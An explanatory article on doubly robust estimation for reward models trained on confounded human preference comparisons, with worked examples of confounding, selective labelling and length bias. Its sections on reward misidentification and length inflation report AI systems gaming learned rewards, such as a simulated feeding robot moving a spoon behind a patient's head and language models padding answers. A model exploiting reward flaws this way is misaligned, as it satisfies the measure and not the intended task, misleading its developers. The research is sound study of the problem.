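# Doubly Robust Estimation for Reward Models Trained on Confounded Human Preferences

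## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons, and what is confounding?

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers fit it to the choices people make between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Doubly robust estimation is a technique from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, often in data that did not come from a controlled experiment. In such data, the people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, and the technique adjusts for these differences. Since 2024 researchers have applied it to preference data, because the people who compare one kind of answer may differ from those who compare another.

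### From comparisons to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions rather than just continue the text. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text, and AI systems supply some of the preference labels. According to Lambert, frontier labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

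Most human labels come from paid annotators in managed production systems, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. Some chat products also show ordinary users two answers and record which one they pick.

The unit of data is a comparison: one prompt $x$ with two answers, $y$ and $y'$, that a rater sees side by side. The label $L$ is the recorded choice, 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. (Some interfaces ask for a strength of preference on a longer scale, but developers usually reduce it to this binary signal before training.) To get from labels to scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

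$$P(L=1 \mid x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood

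$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{w})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $y^w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^l$ the one the rater rejected. A comparison in which the chosen answer already leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the chosen answer trails by two points, it adds about 2.13, so most of the pressure to change comes from choices the model gets wrong.

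Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Since both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes nothing. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with plenty of data, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the average gap between the choice rates in the data and those the model predicts, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If some reward function in the model's family reproduces the rates exactly, the fit recovers those rates. Often none does, because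 Bradley–Terry is restrictive. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time, but the choices of people with mixed tastes need not follow this pattern. The fit then converges to the closest approximation, which depends on which comparisons are common in the data.

In both cases, the model is fitted to the choice rates in the data, which depend on who labelled each comparison. Bradley–Terry training also assumes that every label is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) say this assumption rarely holds. A shared taste for long answers among raters would violate it by introducing label bias, a systematic gap between the choice a rater makes and the judgement the developer wants. Confounding is a different problem that can arise even when every rater reports an honest and sensible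 preference.

### The choices nobody sees

Causal inference starts from potential outcomes, which here are the choices a rater would make on every possible comparison. The potential outcome for one comparison is $L(x;y,y')$. A dataset contains only one, or at most a few, of these choices from each rater. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets up reward modelling in these terms, with the comparison corresponding to a medical treatment and the label to the patient's outcome.

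A natural target is then $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]$, the share of all raters who would choose $y$ over $y'$ if they all saw this comparison. The data instead give the share who chose $y$ among the raters who did see it. The two shares are equal if three conditions all hold.

The first assumption is that the recorded label is the choice this comparison would produce from this rater, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$, where capital letters denote the comparison the rater actually got. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, explain that this requires the outcome not to depend on how a treatment arrives. They pair it with a requirement that one person's treatment not affect other people's outcomes. The assumption can fail in preference data, since a rater who has just judged fifty verbose answers might choose differently on the next comparison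 than they would when fresh. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on preferences as an open question in the field.

The second condition is that there is no unrecorded confounder:

$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \quad \text{for all } x,y,y'$$

This condition means that knowing which comparison a rater labelled does not help predict how that rater would choose on any given comparison. A confounder is a variable that affects both who labels which comparison and what they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the condition concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain.

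The third condition is overlap, also called positivity. Every relevant comparison must have some chance of reaching a rater, $0 < P(X=x,Y=y,Y'=y') < 1$. Taken literally, this cannot realistically hold for text, because almost all possible answers will never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition on underlying features, such as topic, tone and correctness. If these features capture everything that affects the reward, it is enough that every combination of them can occur.

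Given the three conditions, the proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y'] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']$$

The first equality uses the absence of confounding, because restricting attention to the raters who saw the comparison doesn't change the average. The second swaps the potential choice for the recorded one. Overlap guarantees that there are such raters to average over. Inverting the logistic function then gives the difference in rewards:

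$$R(x,y)-R(x,y') = \sigma^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']\big) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with $p$ the observed choice rate. So the data identify reward differences, and only differences; the absolute level stays free even when all three conditions hold. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may do when data come from several environments.

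### Medical experts and technical questions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with a population of medical experts and untrained users who write their own prompts and judge the answers. Experts ask more niche questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than untrained users do. Expertise is therefore a confounder, because it influences both which answers a rater compares and which one the rater prefers.

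An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose all the technical comparisons are a single comparison between a detailed answer and a plain one, and each rater labels either this comparison or something else.

| Rater | Share of raters | Chance of labelling the technical comparison | Chance of choosing the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert | 20% | 80% | 90% |
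| Everyone else | 80% | 10% | 30% |

If all raters judged the technical comparison, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% would choose the detailed answer. But out of 1,000 raters, only 160 experts and 80 others label it. The detailed answer is chosen by 144 of the experts and 24 of the others, or 70% of those who label it. The reward model therefore learns a difference of about +0.85 in favour of detail, which has the wrong sign, since the average choice over all raters corresponds to about −0.32. More data of the same kind would bring the estimate closer to 70%, not 42%.

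The 70% figure accurately describes the people who ask technical questions, though, and a developer whose future users ask the same questions in the same proportions might want it. It becomes an error when the developer takes it as the view of raters in general or uses the model for a population with a different mix.

A rater trait can also affect choices without being a confounder. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, experts still prefer jargon, but they are no longer overrepresented in the technical comparison, and the observed rate is 42%. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) makes the general point that randomly assigning people to texts removes all confounding from outside the text.

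Even with random assignment, a single reward model averages over people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's inputs. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which seriously harms the students who need it. Removing confounding would not help those students, because it corrects the estimate of the average preference, and that average favours mentioning the grant less.

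How often raters choose their own comparisons depends partly on how the data collection is designed. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. The worry is that this could encourage sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter the user's existing beliefs. Confounding seems to be a second reason to give the two jobs to different people. But this is harder in conversations of several turns, where someone has to pick an answer and carry on in real time.

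### Adjusting for a recorded trait

When developers can't randomise, they can still record the trait $C$, here expertise. The second condition then weakens to $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C$, which means that among raters with the same value of $C$, which comparison someone labelled carries no information about how they would choose. The data can't confirm this. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) emphasise in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* that deciding which variables to record takes knowledge of the subject, and that even experts may disagree about whether the list is complete.

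Overlap gets stricter in exchange, since every relevant kind of comparison must have a non-zero chance of being labelled by every relevant kind of rater. If untrained users never asked technical questions, the data would not show what they think of technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a case like this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own type of prompt. They used synthetic labels for the missing combinations and varied how closely the rater's aim was tied to the type of prompt. When one fully determined the other, all three of their reward models fell to just below 55% accuracy on the mismatched combinations, where guessing would give 50%, even though the models received the rater's aim as an input. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* considers overlap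 unlikely to be a binding constraint for text. But its argument concerns texts assigned at random, whereas the problem in HH-RLHF arises because raters with different aims saw different types of prompt.

With $C$ recorded and overlap in place, there are two ways back to the 42%. One goes through the propensity, the probability that a given comparison is shown to, or labelled by, a given kind of rater:

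$$\pi(x,y,y' \mid c) = P(X=x,Y=y,Y'=y' \mid C=c)$$

In the example it is 0.8 for experts and 0.1 for everyone else. The other goes through the outcome model, a prediction of the label from the comparison and the recorded trait:

$$\mu(x,y,y',c) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y',C=c]$$

which is 0.9 for experts and 0.3 for the rest. Statisticians call both of them nuisance models, and often write the pair as $\eta = (\pi,\mu)$. The name reflects their role: an analyst needs them only as a step towards the target and has no interest in them for their own sake.

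The simpler calculation uses the outcome model to predict the choice of every rater, including those who never labelled the comparison, and averages the predictions. If the prediction is 0.9 for each of 200 experts and 0.3 for each of 800 others, the average is 0.42, or 420 out of 1,000.

Inverse-probability weighting uses the propensity instead. It counts each label in inverse proportion to how likely that kind of rater was to supply it:

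$$\hat{\psi}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i L_i}{\hat{\pi}(x,y,y' \mid C_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters, $A_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ labelled this comparison and 0 otherwise, and the hats mark estimates. An expert's label counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. A non-expert's label counts ten times, because each of the 80 non-experts who labelled the comparison represents ten non-experts. The 144 expert votes for the detailed answer become 180, the 24 non-expert votes for it become 240, and the total is again 420 out of 1,000. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as generally more stable.

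An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. The weighted estimator is consistent if the propensity model is correct, and the regression-style average is consistent if the outcome model is correct. Each is generally inconsistent if its model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines the two and is consistent if at least one of the models is correct.

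Either way, the dataset must record $C$. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref, with 227 annotators, as one of the few public preference datasets that even identify who made each judgement.

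## Is a rater's preference for long or polished answers confounding?

Knowing who made each judgement only helps with distortions that depend on who labelled what. The best-known distortion in preference data is length bias, a tendency to favour long and heavily formatted answers, and much of it may have other causes. Length is a property of the answer, not the rater, so it isn't a confounder in the sense used so far, although researchers often describe it as one. At least four causal structures can produce length bias. Adjusting for who labelled what corrects one of them, and a similar adjustment sometimes corrects a second.

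### Length belongs to the answer

Length is part of what the rater is comparing, so it resembles the dose of a drug rather than the patient's age. The outcome and propensity models both take the full text of the two answers as input, so there is no separate length variable to adjust for.

Suppose 60% of all raters would choose the longer of two equally good answers. Then $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]$ is 0.6. Even a perfect correction for confounding would give the longer answer a reward about 0.41 higher, when the developer wants the two rewards to be equal.

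Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) nevertheless drew length as a confounder in *Loose lips sink ships*. Their causal graph contains features that reflect what people really want, length as a nuisance feature that also affects the reward, and a noise term for annotators' prejudices and mistakes. They suggest that length may be correlated with the wanted features because the two share a cause, or because of biases in data collection, such as annotators who like longer sentences. But the graph has no rater trait that influences which comparisons a person labels, and no step at which some comparisons get a label and others don't. It represents raters only through the noise term, which affects only the label, so it can't describe the medical experts in the earlier example.

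The graph closely follows one for simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). In that graph, the nuisance features have no effect on the true reward.

Length is a confounder if the treatment is only the content of an answer. It tends to change with content and also affects raters' choices, so it distorts estimates of content's effect. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, draw content and length as two causes of the answer. They argue that ordinary preference pairs can't isolate the effect of length, because length and content vary together. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead treat style signals inside the reward model as mediators, meaning steps on the path from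 an answer to its score. Both diagrams make sense, but they describe which features of an answer earn its reward, and neither includes a variable for the rater.

### Four causes of the same pattern

| Structure | Why long answers win | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A rater trait affects both which comparisons someone labels and which answers they choose | Recording the trait and adjusting for it, or assigning comparisons at random |
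| Selective labelling | Whether a rater gives a label depends on the answers, or on what the rater thinks of them | Modelling the chance of feedback, if recorded variables explain it; otherwise, labels from a random sample |
| Length tied to quality | Raters want quality, but the longer answer is usually also the better one | Comparisons in which length and quality come apart |
| Label bias | Raters reward length for its own sake | Better labels or a different target |

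The medical example is a case of confounding, but a developer who saw the detailed answer win too often might well call it length bias, because that answer would usually be the longer one.

**Selective labelling** arises mostly when developers learn from ordinary users, who can ignore a request for feedback. *CausalRM*, a framework for such data, is based on the observation that users mainly give feedback on answers they feel strongly about. Suppose 1,000 users see a long answer and a short one, and 500 prefer each. If 40% of those who prefer the long answer vote, but only 20% of the others do, the votes split 200 to 100, and the long answer appears to win 67% of the time.

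*CausalRM* weights the training samples using the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. This works if recorded variables explain who votes. In the example, voting depends on the choice, so weighting by recorded traits would still give 67% unless those traits account for the difference. To correct this, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users and get nearly all of them to answer.

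Indirect signals, such as whether a user copies an answer, raise the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models copying as requiring both that the user likes the answer and that the user acts on it, so an answer that nobody copied may still have been good. People might copy a long draft email but only read a one-line fact, and a reward model trained to treat copying as approval would then learn to favour length. Weighting is more likely to work here because the dataset contains the answers and their lengths.

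Length can be tied to quality, because a complete answer often needs more words. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept that length may be legitimate to optimise, because longer answers may be more informative. *One Bias After Another* (2026), drawing on earlier work, says that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain length bias well, and that it helps to separate a response's desirability from its information density.

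The trouble is that the labels may not show which of the two raters care about. Suppose they only want relevant, correct points, and each point is worth one unit of reward. Suppose also that in every comparison, each extra point comes with 50 extra words. A reward model that gives $a$ per point and $b$ per word then predicts a difference of

$$a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell = (a + 50b)\,\Delta q$$

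where $\Delta q$ is the difference in points and $\Delta \ell = 50\,\Delta q$ the difference in words. The labels determine only the sum $a+50b$. A model with $a=1$ and $b=0$ fits them exactly as well as one with $a=0$ and $b=0.02$. But if a language model adds 500 words of padding, its reward doesn't change under the first and rises by 10 under the second.

The data lack overlap between features because they contain no answers that are short and complete, or long and empty. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Weighting the labels by rater wouldn't either, because both reward models fit every group of raters equally well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are spurious and which matter for quality, and that length can carry the effect of several mechanisms at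 once.

Some raters seem to reward length itself, or at least use it as a shortcut, which biases their labels. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. Random assignment and complete records do not remove this bias.

Whether a preference for long or polished answers counts as label bias depends on what the developer wants. *One Bias After Another* allows reward models some sensitivity to length, but holds that verbosity alone should not make them prefer an incorrect answer. It tests this with school maths problems, whose correct solutions can be very short or very long.

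### High accuracy, wrong reward

A reward model can go wrong even if no rater prefers long answers. Tien and colleagues showed this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They computed the preference labels from a known reward function, so there were no human raters to introduce confounding or label bias. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, trained a robot controller to maximise the learned reward, and compared it with a controller trained on the true reward.

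| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

They call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has low error on test data but leads to poor behaviour when a system optimises it. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from in front during training. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. When the controller optimised the learned reward, it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, where the signed difference is negative and the learned reward is even higher.

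Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. The same can happen with padding if long answers in a preference dataset are usually good.

Tien and colleagues also simulated a form of selective labelling, in which the rater skipped any comparison where both behaviours scored below a threshold. Test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect rater who labelled everything, but the resulting controller performed far worse.

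### How strong is the lean?

Human labels often lean only slightly towards longer answers. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets, then trained reward models on each and used them for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before and after reinforcement learning (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
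|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | No raters | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

(Tokens are the word pieces that language models process. The correlation is across eight answers to the same prompt. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, in bands 20 tokens wide.)

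The strongest lean toward longer answers, 63.1%, is in RLCD, which has no raters. A language model generated the preferred and rejected answers from different prompts, for instance with an instruction to be unhelpful for the rejected one, and the labels came from the prompts. Neither confounding by rater traits nor a human taste for length can therefore explain the lean. It must come from how the answers were generated, probably because a model prompted to be helpful writes more.

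*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found an even smaller length gap, with chosen responses averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Formatting seems to matter more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

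Training often turns a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence on most training examples, and that their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when those predictions were wrong. Length seems easy to learn from labels that are otherwise hard to predict.

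Reinforcement learning adds a second round of amplification. If every comparison had odds of 55.7 to 44.3, the longer answer would lead by only about 0.23 in reward. But training doesn't make the language model write the longer answer 55.7% of the time. It keeps pushing towards whatever scores higher, until something else stops it. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% with the learned reward. (The judges were simulated annotators, which may like length themselves.)

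The size of the effect varies a lot. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model lengthened answers by 2% to 34%, depending on the language model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reported that standard training doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified version raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens, so most of the extra length was probably unnecessary.

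Some reward models are much less sensitive to length than others, so a small bias in human labels doesn't always become a large one in the model. Shinoda and colleagues tested three reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and split the comparisons by whether the better answer was the longer one. A 7-billion-parameter model called FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% of the time when it wasn't. It had similar gaps for paragraph breaks (93.2% and 75.6%) and exclamation marks (90.8% and 71.1%). The other two models had almost no gap for length, at 89.9% and 89.3% for one with 2 billion parameters and 96.7% and 95.7% for one with 70 billion.

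### Telling the causes apart

A figure like WebGPT's 55.7% is compatible with all four structures. It pools the raters, so it can't be used to tell whether raters who like long answers labelled more of the comparisons that contained long answers.

Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't settle whether a preference for length is confounding either. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, not much better than guessing. We'd expect accuracy to fall if length carries real information about quality, but also if raters simply like length, because a model that ignores length then predicts their choices less well. Balancing also throws away data, which may account for some of the fall. On RLCD, balancing barely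 reduced the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Editing the answers is more informative. Kim and colleagues change an answer's length while keeping its meaning, and flag a comparison as length-biased if more than half of the edited versions reverse the reward model's ranking. This tests whether the reward model relies on length, but finding out where that reliance came from requires showing the edited answers to people too.

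Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate it while leaving the rest roughly unchanged, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. The raters didn't write the questions and judged every pair, which largely removes confounding and selective labelling. If the rewrites also kept quality about the same, as intended, the raters' preferences mostly reflect their own taste.

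People slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while a strong reward model clearly favoured them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. Across all five, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A general human taste for such features is therefore unlikely to be the main reason reward models favour them. However, other people labelled the training data, so the gap could come from confounding or selective labelling in that data, as well as from features tied to quality.

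List formatting is the exception. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and the reward models preferred it about as often as people did. Raters do like lists, and whether this counts as label bias depends on whether the developer thinks lists make answers better.

The experiment is small, and its artificial rewrites may not resemble natural differences between answers. It also can't show how much of the preference for long or polished answers in existing datasets is due to confounding. To measure this, a developer would have to record a rater trait such as expertise and check whether the preference shrinks after adjusting for it.

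## Why is one correct nuisance model enough?

Suppose a developer records raters' expertise and wants to know what share of all raters would prefer a long answer to a short one. Half the raters are experts, who usually label the comparison and usually prefer the long answer. The other half are casual raters, who seldom label it and tend to prefer the short one.

| Rater | Share of raters | Chance of labelling the comparison | Chance of choosing the long answer | Labels per 1,000 raters | Labels for the long answer |
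|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 400 | 360 |
| Casual | 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |

If everyone labelled the comparison, 65% would choose the long answer. But 400 of the 500 collected labels, or 80%, favour it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives the long answer a reward lead of 1.39, when its true lead is 0.62.

As in the medical example, either nuisance model fixes this if it is correct. The outcome model's predictions average 0.65 over all raters, and weighting the votes by their inverse propensities gives 360 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 650 votes out of 1,000, or 0.65.

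However, the developer has to estimate these models and may get them wrong. An outcome model that leaves out expertise would predict 0.8 for every rater, because that is the average label in its training data. A propensity model that leaves out expertise would give every rater a 0.5 probability of labelling the comparison, because half of all raters labelled it. In either case, the method that relies on the incorrect model would again estimate 0.80.

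### Predicting, then correcting the prediction

The standard doubly robust estimator is the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator (AIPW). With the comparison fixed, the notation can be lighter: $m(C)$ is the outcome model, $e(C)$ is the propensity, and $R$ is 1 if a rater labelled the comparison and 0 otherwise. Hats mark fitted versions. The estimator is

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(C_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat e(C_i)}\big(L_i-\hat m(C_i)\big)\right]$$

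The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second term uses the residual $L_i-\hat m(C_i)$, the gap between a rater's actual choice and the prediction. Only raters who labelled the comparison have a residual, and each residual gets the usual inverse-probability weight. The weighted residuals estimate the predictions' average error, and the estimator adds this estimate as a correction.

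In this example, the outcome model wrongly predicts 0.8 for everyone, but the propensities are correct. The 400 experts who labelled the comparison chose the long answer at a rate 0.1 higher than predicted. Each of their labels has a weight of 1.25, so this adds 50 votes. The 100 casual raters chose it at a rate 0.4 lower than predicted, and each of their labels has a weight of 5, which removes 200 votes. The net correction is −150 votes per 1,000 raters, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

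Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the propensity is wrong, set to 0.5 for everyone. The predictions already average 0.65. Among the experts, 360 residuals of +0.1 cancel 40 of −0.9, and the casual raters' residuals cancel in the same way. The wrong propensity counts every label twice, but doubling residuals that sum to zero in each group still gives zero, so the estimate stays at 0.65.

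If both models are wrong, the experts' residuals add 80 votes and the casual raters' residuals remove 80, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.80. The residuals cancel because the outcome model predicts the average label, which makes them sum to zero over the raters who labelled. Weighting them all equally keeps the sum at zero.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
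|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 for everyone | Right | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Right | 0.5 for everyone | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 for everyone | 0.5 for everyone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

### The bias is a product of two errors

The general proof takes three steps. It treats the fitted models as fixed functions, as if the developer had trained them on other data.

Start with raters who share the same value of $C$. A fraction $e(C)$ of them label the comparison. If no unrecorded trait affects both labelling and choosing, those who label it choose the long answer at the same rate, $m(C)$, as those who don't. The average residual, counting zero for raters without a label, is therefore

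$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(L-\hat m)\mid C\big] = e\,(m-\hat m)$$

Next, divide by the fitted propensity, add the prediction and average over all raters:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\psi] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat m + \frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m-\hat m)\right]$$

Finally, subtract the target, $\psi=\mathbb{E}[m]$, which we can also write as $\mathbb{E}[\hat m + (m-\hat m)]$. The predictions cancel, leaving

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e}{\hat e}-1\right)(m-\hat m)\right]$$

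The first factor is zero if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) derives the same expression as the remainder of a kind of Taylor expansion.

With both models wrong, the experts contribute (0.8/0.5 − 1) × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.06, and the casual raters contribute (0.2/0.5 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.24. The average is 0.15, the gap between 0.80 and 0.65.

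The formula implies a slightly more general result than the usual claim that one model must be correct for all raters. The product is zero for a given kind of rater if either model is correct for that kind, and it need not be the same model each time. Suppose the propensity model is correct for experts but wrongly assigns 0.5 to casual raters, while the outcome model is correct for casual raters but wrongly predicts 0.8 for experts. The bias is still zero, even though neither model is correct for all raters.

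"Correct" is also a weaker requirement than it may sound. A correct outcome model only has to predict the share of each kind of rater who would choose the long answer, not each person's choice. It will still mispredict the one expert in ten who prefers the short answer. A correct propensity model can be even easier to obtain. If a developer assigns comparisons with chosen probabilities and the raters always answer, the propensities are known exactly, and the estimator is consistent however bad the outcome model is.

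### How statisticians found the property

Inverse probability weighting goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) extended it to regressions where some people's data are incomplete. Unlabelled comparisons pose a similar missing-data problem. Kennedy notes that estimating the average of a partly missing outcome is mathematically the same as estimating the average outcome if everyone received a treatment.

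Robins and colleagues introduced a class of weighted estimators and proved that the best one has the lowest variance possible under their assumptions. Their consistency result required the propensity, the probability that data are missing, to be known or modelled correctly. The choice of estimator within the class affected only precision.

*Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) credits Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing that one of these estimators is doubly robust. Their 1999 paper, *Adjusting for Nonignorable Drop-Out Using Semiparametric Nonresponse Models*, was mainly about a different problem, in which people leave a study for reasons related to the outcome. The exact origin of double robustness is a little unclear, since Kang and Schafer (2007) cite a 1995 paper by Robins and Rotnitzky for it. Kang and Schafer also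 point out that many other types of estimator are doubly robust.

The 1999 paper also showed that the estimator can be rewritten as an ordinary regression, and Bang and Robins turned this into a simple recipe. The analyst fits the propensity model, adds $1/\hat e$ to the outcome regression as an extra predictor, and averages the predictions over everyone. In the example, an outcome model that leaves out expertise can only fit a constant. With the extra predictor, least squares gives

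$$\hat m = 1.07 - \frac{0.133}{\hat e}$$

which comes to 0.9 for experts and 0.4 for casual raters. More generally, fitting the extra coefficient forces the weighted residuals to sum to zero, so the model has already absorbed the AIPW correction. If the regression is logistic, the estimate also stays between 0 and 1. Kennedy warns that the AIPW estimate can fall outside that range. For preference data this would be awkward, because no reward difference corresponds to a choice rate above 1.

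Bang and Robins tested the recipe on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 people each, with some people's outcomes missing. The true average was 1.

| Method | Outcome model | Propensity model | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | Right | Not used | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Regression alone | Wrong | Not used | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Weighting alone | Not used | Right | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weighting alone | Not used | Wrong | −0.31 | 0.12 |
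| Doubly robust | Right | Right | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | −0.32 | 0.12 |

The biases match the theory closely. But the two models aren't interchangeable, since a wrong outcome model nearly triples the variance even when the propensities are right. In a second simulation, where the true treatment effect was 2, the doubly robust estimate was 0.09 too low when only the propensity model was right. The guarantee applies to large samples, and 500 people may be too few for it to hold exactly.

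Bang and Robins accept that in practice both models are always somewhat wrong. They defend the method on the grounds that its bias is small if either model is nearly right, which gives the analyst "two chances" instead of one. (How badly it does when both are wrong depends on how the errors line up.)

Bang and Robins also suggest comparing the doubly robust estimate with the estimates from regression and weighting alone, since a large gap suggests that one of the models is wrong. But agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right. If both models leave out expertise in the example, all three methods give 0.80. Bang and Robins acknowledge that this can happen and think it may be uncommon. I expect it to be fairly common with preference data, because a developer who never thought of a trait would leave it out of both models.

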